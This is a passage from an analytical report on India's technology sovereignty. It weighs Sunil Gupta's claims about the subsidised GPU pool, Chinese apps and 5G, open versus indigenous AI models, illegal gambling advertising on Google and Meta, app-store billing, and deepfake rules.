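Even at that price, many of the chips lack users. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide. It also plans to buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 GPUs itself, so that the suppliers don't lose money.

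The usage figures support the official's account. By August the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects. 45,000 GPUs running day and night would supply that many hours in less than nine days. The total may leave out chips reserved for the largest model builders, since the Centre for Society and Policy counted 22,754 GPUs allocated by November 2025. But the pool had more than 34,000 GPUs six months earlier, so about a third were unallocated even by this count.

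Sunil Gupta may still be right despite the idle chips. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs wired together in one place for months, and a pool divided among 15 suppliers can have plenty of spare hours but no such cluster free. Applicants who want a subsidy must also wait for a committee to review their project. Still, the supply of chips no longer looks like the main constraint for the typical Indian start-up.

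Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the scarce input is data, especially speech and text in India's many languages. He objects that more than 40% of the mission's budget goes to compute, which gets cheaper every year without India's help. This is a good argument about cost but a weaker one about sovereignty, because falling prices don't help a country if the seller's government cuts off its supply.

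The pool's GPUs come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. *The Case for Open Compute Architecture*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, warns that buying such hardware deepens India's dependence on a few companies and on US export law. Indian companies own the machines, which meets Gupta's test of control for as long as the machines last, but they can't replace them without the US government's consent.

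The pool has helped Indians build models. The government chose 20 proposals from 506 applications, and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists the first results. Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Gnani.AI has launched a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator. BharatGen, which the government funds entirely, has a 17-billion-parameter model that works in 22 Indian languages.

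### Chinese apps and 5G

Gupta overstates India's break with China. "In June 2020, we banned all Chinese platforms in India," he said. "Not one, but all." On 29 June 2020, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash, the government blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. It blocked about 200 more in three further rounds that year. The blocks covered the biggest Chinese apps, but they applied only to the apps the government listed, never to Chinese platforms as a class. Chinese brands such as Vivo and Xiaomi kept a large share of India's phone market. Later in the interview, Gupta said, accurately, that India had removed "certain players from the Chinese side".

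One of the 59, the fashion retailer Shein, returned in 2025 on terms that fit his definition. India's Reliance runs the app under licence and keeps the customer data in India.

His claim about 5G is closer to the truth. He says India has built "a complete 5G telecom network with no technology from China", and that it is "probably the only network in the world like this". The government left Huawei and ZTE out of the 5G trials in 2021 and has since required operators to buy new equipment from approved sources. Reliance Jio wrote its own core software and bought radio equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. Airtel bought from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. The main suppliers are therefore not Chinese, but their equipment may still contain Chinese components. Operators also did not have to remove Chinese equipment from their older networks.

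India is not the only country to build 5G networks without Huawei and ZTE. Australia barred both companies from its networks in 2018, and American and Japanese operators also built theirs without them. India showed that a country can do this and still offer some of the cheapest mobile data in the world. Jio's software gives India more control, but the country still relies on imported radios. It replaced Chinese suppliers with Swedish, Finnish and South Korean ones that it trusted more.

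### Russia's mistake and India's offer

Gupta cites Russia as a warning about dependence on America. He says it "became too dependent" on US technology before the war in Ukraine "and paid the price for that", and concludes that "big tech is nobody's friend".

Russia's experience supports Gupta more strongly on payments than on chips. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, Russians could still use their cards at home, because a domestic company that Russia had set up after earlier sanctions had processed all such payments since 2015. Russian engineers had also designed two families of computer chips, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan and stopped after the invasion of Ukraine. UPI gives India similar protection for domestic payments, but an Indian GPU that only a foreign factory could make would be as vulnerable as Russia's chips were.

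Gupta says the sanctions also forced Indian IT companies to drop their Russian clients, and that a start-up with American investors may be unable to accept Russian money. Cooperation with Russia continues mainly between governments and scientists, in fields including AI and quantum technology. He would like to extend it to health technology and smart manufacturing once the war and the sanctions end.

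Gupta presents India to the West as "a partner in resilience". He rejects the idea that India is the new China, a cheap workshop, and says customers can trust Indian hardware and software to contain no backdoors. The government has moved in the same direction. At the February summit, India joined Pax Silica, a coalition with the United States and others to secure the supply of chips.

There is some tension between warning Indians about American technology and promoting India as a dependable part of the same supply chain. Gupta could answer that dependence is safer when it is mutual, as it is in skilled labour, since American companies would struggle without their Indian engineers. In software, however, India is much more dependent on the United States than the reverse. Srivastava (2025) writes in *Act Before It's Too Late, Build a Sovereign Digital Backbone* that more than 25 million government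 and company laptops in India run Microsoft Windows and over 500 million phones run Google's Android. An American order to suspend updates would hurt India within weeks, whereas India would need far longer to do comparable damage by withholding engineers.

### A narrower aim

Gupta admits that no country is fully sovereign, which leaves open how much India should try to build. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* argues that India needs a resilient technology ecosystem and the freedom to choose technology in its own interest, but that it need not do everything itself and may not be able to build every layer of AI at home. Alphabet alone spent 91 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, so it spends the equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget about every five days. The paper recommends that India instead rely on open-source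 models, which anyone can download and run, and concentrate on getting AI widely used in farming, health and education.

Its example is an app that identifies crop pests. A specialised model, trained on local crops and diseases, recognises the insect in a farmer's photograph. A small language model then gives the remedy in the farmer's language, aloud if necessary. Neither model has to be among the world's most powerful. Collecting the pictures is the hard part, because in many cases nobody has yet assembled the data. The institution also wants the government to publish any publicly funded model or code so that other Indian developers can build on it.

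In NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*, Krishnan called the advice to use open models and focus on applications "fairly sound", but said the government had decided after consulting experts that India needed to build some models of its own. He said foreign models learn too little from Indian languages, and India would not want "somebody else" to hold the kill switch.

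He has a point about languages, although developers can train an open model further on Indian text. The kill switch is a better argument against renting a model over the internet than against downloading one. Once an Indian hospital has an open model on its own servers, the developer can't take it back. Gupta's definition depends on who has final control, regardless of who wrote the software, so the downloaded model meets it about as well as an Indian one. The model could still contain a hidden flaw, and India would have to inspect it much as he proposes to inspect imported chips.

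Gupta and Takshashila therefore differ mainly over how much to attempt. He wants India to "keep moving up the ladder" in every layer towards 90. Takshashila would leave the most advanced models to others, hoping that companies from several countries compete to supply them. Takshashila's plan is easier to act on because Gupta sets no budget or order of priority beyond everyday chips. The government is pursuing both approaches. In November its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he wanted India to be the world's capital of AI applications, while his ministry was finishing the roadmap for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

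Takshashila accepts that open models will usually lag behind the best and thinks this is fine for most uses. A farmer loses little, for example, if her pest app runs on last year's model. Cybersecurity is the hardest case for that view, because a bank that defends itself with last year's model may face an attacker who has this year's. Gateway House, a foreign-policy think tank in Mumbai, points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in whole operating systems without human help, and warns that the safety of India's banks depends on a foreign company's goodwill.

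## Platform power: gambling advertisements, app stores and deepfakes

Gupta worries that American technology companies might cut India off, but he also objects to their power to decide which advertisements, apps and political posts Indians see when services are running normally. He calls for platform neutrality, the principle that a platform should not favour some content, sellers or apps over others for its own ends. In March 2025 his foundation challenged Google and Meta over illegal gambling sites that advertise to Indians.

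### Where the visits came from

The foundation examined four foreign betting sites, Parimatch, Stake, 1xBet and Batery Bet, and put their traffic at 1.6 billion visits between October and December 2024, or about 17 million a day. Vixio's *India's Illegal Gambling Market Flourishing Amid Lax Regulation* (2025) breaks the total down by how visitors reached the sites, and other press reports give more exact figures for referrals and social media.

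| Route to the site | Visits, in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (typing the address) | almost 1,100 | 70% |
| Referral from other websites | 247.5 | 16% |
| Search engines | 184 | 12% |
| Social media and messaging apps | 42.8 | 3% |

Outsiders can only estimate such traffic. Britain's Gambling Commission, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, estimated that illegal gambling sites there had 36 million visits in May 2024, with a 95% range of 21 to 54 million. The Indian totals probably have a wide margin of error too.

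Gupta made a larger claim when the study came out. Just after accusing Google and Meta of profiting from gambling advertisements, he said in Deccan Herald's *Joint effort from big tech, govt crucial to fight illegal online gambling*, "At least one-third of their traffic is coming via these websites." If he meant Google and Meta, the claim conflicts with his own foundation's figures, in which search and social media together supplied about 14% of visits and social media alone under 3%. He may have meant all visits that started on some other website, which come to about 30%, but more than half of those were referrals. Shinde, in *Meta, Google must help combat India's illegal gambling, betting mkt*, lists pornography, sports, streaming and file-sharing sites as the main sources of referrals.

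The study's best-known number, an illegal market of more than 100 billion dollars a year, came from another think tank, the Think Change Forum. MediaNews4U describes it as deposits, which are much larger than losses because gamblers may deposit the same money many times. In LexisNexis' *242 'illegal betting and gambling' sites blocked* (2026), former industry representatives gave far lower conservative estimates of hundreds of crores of rupees a month (a crore is ten million). Even 900 crores a month would be only about 1.2 billion dollars a year. The two estimates may measure different things, but they differ by a factor of about eighty, which is too much to treat the larger one as settled fact.

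### What the traffic can show about advertising

The 3% figure doesn't rule out a larger role for Meta's advertisements in bringing people to betting sites. If a man clicked on a betting advertisement on Facebook on 1 October and then typed in the site's address twice a week until the end of December, the traffic data would show one visit from social media and 26 direct visits, even though the advertisement brought him in. If he had clicked in September, the October to December data would show only his direct visits. Another man with the same record of direct visits may have heard about the site from a friend. Distinguishing between the two would require asking new customers how they first found the site.

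A larger study by the consumer-policy group CUTS, covering 15 operators and more than 5 billion visits from India in the year to March 2025, found much the same pattern. Two-thirds of the visits were direct, and search engines brought 652 million, or at most 13%. According to Bose (2025), in *Google's blind spot?*, search probably matters more than that because CUTS had no data on paid traffic. Three-quarters of visits to the operator Stake were direct, while 1win, Dafabet and Bet365 relied more on search results, and therefore on Google's ranking.

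The advertisements are better evidence against Meta. In *Quantifying the Illicit Ecosystem of Betting Apps in India*, Vaidya and Garimella searched Meta's public archive of advertisements for betting terms and retrieved about 340,000 that ran between 2023 and 2025. Filtering by software and then by hand left 10,526 that were about betting. More than 99% of these presented gambling as easy money. In the wider collection, more than 60% of the advertisements ran for only one to three days, which may have helped advertisers avoid detection. One advertisement had a caption about cooking but linked to a casino app.

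One author labelled all the advertisements, so the percentages that depend on judgement are less certain than the existence of the advertisements. Meta sold thousands of betting advertisements aimed at Indians, but for most of them the archive lacks reliable figures on spending and reach, which Meta does publish in Europe. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much it earned from the advertisements or how many gamblers they brought to betting companies.

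### Liability, and then a ban

The foundation proposed making Google and Meta legally liable as enablers of the illegal market. It also wanted them to stop paid gambling advertisements, remove users' posts that promote illegal sites and suspend influencers who endorse them, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta, Google cooperation critical to dismantle illegal gambling* (2025). Gupta argued that the companies have no interest in stopping the operators because the operators are "funding the big tech".

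Google rejected the broader accusation in July 2025, after the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, summoned Google and Meta in a money-laundering inquiry. Google said it prohibited advertisements for illegal gambling and was cooperating fully, according to The Week's *Google officials depose before ED in online betting linked PMLA case* (2025). Meta did not respond to the news agency. According to Public Gaming, Meta's rules require gambling advertisers to get written approval and prove that they may legally operate in the places they target.

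Gupta has a good case on paid advertisements. A platform that reviews an advertisement and takes money for it has more responsibility than one that hosts a user's post, and the archive shows that Meta's written rules did not keep betting advertisements out. His case is weaker for search results, which nobody pays Google to show. Even perfect enforcement on both advertisements and search results would not stop the 70% of visits that are direct, so it would slow the recruitment of new gamblers but existing ones would carry on.

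Blocking payments, which the foundation also recommended, would reach both groups because every gambler has to deposit money. Operators collect UPI deposits through "mule" accounts, which are bank accounts in the names of ordinary people who let others use them. Vixio notes that the government had failed to follow through on tighter rules for UPI payments to gambling operators. UPI, which Gupta holds up as India's great success, therefore helped sustain the trade, as did the American platforms he criticised.

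He also wanted a whitelist of gambling companies that paid their taxes and a blacklist of the rest. This would have helped Indian gaming firms, which were losing customers to untaxed foreign rivals. LexisNexis mentions industry-funded studies that gave the same warning about illegal sites, but does not include the foundation's study among them. The shared interest is a reason to check the study's market estimates, though it doesn't show that the industry paid for them.

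Parliament went much further in August 2025 with the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which bans all online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance, according to the University of Exeter's *"Exploitative" online money gaming in India*. The ban left almost no one to include on Gupta's whitelist. Operators face up to three years in prison and fines of 10 million rupees. Advertisers face up to two years in prison and fines of up to 5 million rupees, according to The Daily Brief's *In India, all (online) bets are off*.

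Google stopped accepting advertisements for rummy and fantasy sports in India on 21 January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Google Ads bans Rummy and Fantasy sports promotions in India* (2026). This mostly affected firms that had been legal until the Act. Illegal operators were harder to remove, and had also ignored earlier curbs on digital betting advertisements, which Insider Sport (2025) dates to 2022. In December 2025, the newsroom Rest of World found at least 140 banned gambling advertisements running on Meta in India, according to Scroll.

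The Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's self-regulator, reported 4,858 gambling and betting advertisements in the first year of the law. Almost 97% were in Meta's archive, on Instagram or on websites, according to exchange4media's *One year of PROGA* (2026). Because that figure includes other websites, it doesn't show Meta's own share. The council found 65% of the advertisements in the first three months, or about 1,050 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month afterwards, although the numbers later rose again. The drop may reflect the law, the cricket calendar or how hard the council was looking.

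By January 2026 the government had blocked 7,800 gambling sites. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Defy India Ban on Online Betting Platforms* (2026) reports that the technology ministry acknowledged in a letter that April that users were still reaching gambling sites. The evidence since the ban supports the foundation's 2025 warning that operators quickly move a blocked site to a new address.

### Whose app-store campaign?

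The Alliance of Digital India Foundation (ADIF), a lobby group for Indian start-ups, is separate from Gupta's similarly named Digital India Foundation. ADIF, not Gupta, published the study *Towards Regulating App Stores* with the consultancy The Quantum Hub, as reported in 9to5Mac's *New study shows monopolistic practices of Apple and Google app stores*. ADIF also testified twice in 2022 to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Finance, which produced the report *Anti-Competitive Practices by Big Tech Companies* (2022).

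The dispute is over who may handle payments inside an app. When a customer bought a 100-rupee subscription in an Android app, Google's rules required the developer to use Google's billing system, and Google kept 30 rupees, or 15 in some cases. Without the rule, the developer could have taken the money over UPI almost free. Google says its commission also pays for the store, its security checks and its reach. The start-ups reply that they can't switch to another store. Google's store supplied 90% of downloads on Android, according to India's competition regulator, and Gupta puts Android's share of Indian phone users at 97 or 98%. The regulator fined Google 9.4 billion rupees over its billing rules in October 2022, and an appeals tribunal cut the fine to 2.2 billion in March 2025.

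The committee used the term "platform neutrality" for a related problem, a platform that favours its own products. It cited an allegation that Google had skewed its app store's search results towards Google Pay, its own UPI app, and had phone makers preinstall the app. If so, a public payment system open to every app still depended on how a private company displayed those apps in its store.

The committee found that one or two companies often come to dominate a digital market within three to five years, before regulators can finish a case. It therefore wanted rules that apply in advance. The government's draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024 followed that approach and took the EU's Digital Markets Act as its model. Google, Meta and Uber argued that the bill would hold back innovation. The government withdrew the draft in August 2025 and promised a market study before revising it, according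 to *Big Tech Lobbying in India* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power. SOMO attributes the withdrawal to lobbying by American companies and large Indian ones. Until a new bill passes, the regulator has to pursue platforms one case at a time, after the harm has occurred.

### Labelled and unlabelled fakes

Some of the betting advertisements on Meta were deepfakes, AI-made recordings of real people saying things they never said. Vaidya and Garimella judged that almost 15% of the relevant advertisements, or about 1,560, used AI-manipulated media. In several, the cricketer Virat Kohli or the businessman Mukesh Ambani appeared to recommend a gambling game called Aviator.

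In the Stimson Center interview, Gupta described the same fraud using deepfakes of Prime Minister Modi, which appear "almost on a weekly basis" and urge people to join a scheme and get rich. He wants platforms to take these down, but he considers AI "fair game" in politics if the user discloses it and does not intend to deceive. His example is Bhashini's translation of Modi's speeches. He argues that refusing such uses would only leave the technology to bad actors.

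The two examples are easy to classify because the translation is labelled and conveys what Modi said, whereas the unlabelled scam invents his words. In January 2024 the DMK, then Tamil Nadu's governing party, showed an AI video of its late leader M. Karunanidhi praising his son's government. Everyone present knew that he had died in 2018, so nobody was deceived about the technology, but he had never spoken those words. A rule requiring only disclosure would allow the video. The interviewer, Peter Slezkine, suggested a stricter test, that synthetic media should reflect what the politician really said, and Gupta agreed with his summary. That test would rule the video out.

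Gupta also hopes that labels will teach people what to trust. He says that if a video has a watermark it is genuine, "and if it doesn't, it is not". This rule is risky for voters. A bystander's phone recording of a minister taking a bribe would have no official watermark, and the minister could dismiss it as fake. A fraudster can also copy a visible mark. A digital signature is harder to forge, but it proves only who issued a video, and parties would sign the clips that suit them.

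Much of his approach was already Indian law when he gave the interview. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. Three hours is a sensible limit for an active financial scam, but it leaves platforms little time to question an order to remove a political joke.

### Neutral platforms and government orders

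"Platforms should not have an opinion on this," Gupta said of political content. He compared platforms to internet providers, which India's net neutrality rules bar from favouring some websites over others. He accused platforms of having promoted or suppressed content according to their own leanings, but gave no examples.

An internet provider can carry every web page on equal terms, but a social network can't do the same with posts because it has to put some above others. Any order favors someone. Showing the newest posts first favors people who post most often, and ranking by popularity favors people who provoke the most. In practice, a neutral platform would be one that publishes its ranking rules and applies them equally to all parties.

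Gupta also supports the state's power to have content removed on grounds of national security, the public interest, market manipulation and harm to democracy. He says India has been "very strict" with platforms that resisted. This is consistent with neutrality if platforms are carriers that obey the law and hold no views of their own. But if platforms may not judge what harms the public interest, officials have to, and they answer to ministers who want to win elections.

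The safeguards against misuse are weak. The Information Technology Act lets the government block content on grounds such as security and public order, and the blocking rules keep its orders confidential, so the person who posted the content may never learn why it was blocked. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by X, formerly Twitter, to a portal through which officials send takedown notices. Courts have sometimes limited the government's powers. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 rule under which platforms could lose legal protection for keeping up posts about the government's business that a government fact-checking unit had marked as false. Gupta praises the fact-checking unit at the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, for staying alert to fakes.

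The question matters more in Gupta's case because he ran technology for the BJP, the party that now controls these powers. He was building its online campaign in opposition in August 2012, when the Congress-led government ordered blocks on Twitter accounts, including those of journalists critical of it. Modi blacked out his profile picture in protest at what he called a crackdown on free speech. An independent body that reviewed takedown orders would protect the government's opponents whichever party was in power, but Gupta did not propose one in the interview.
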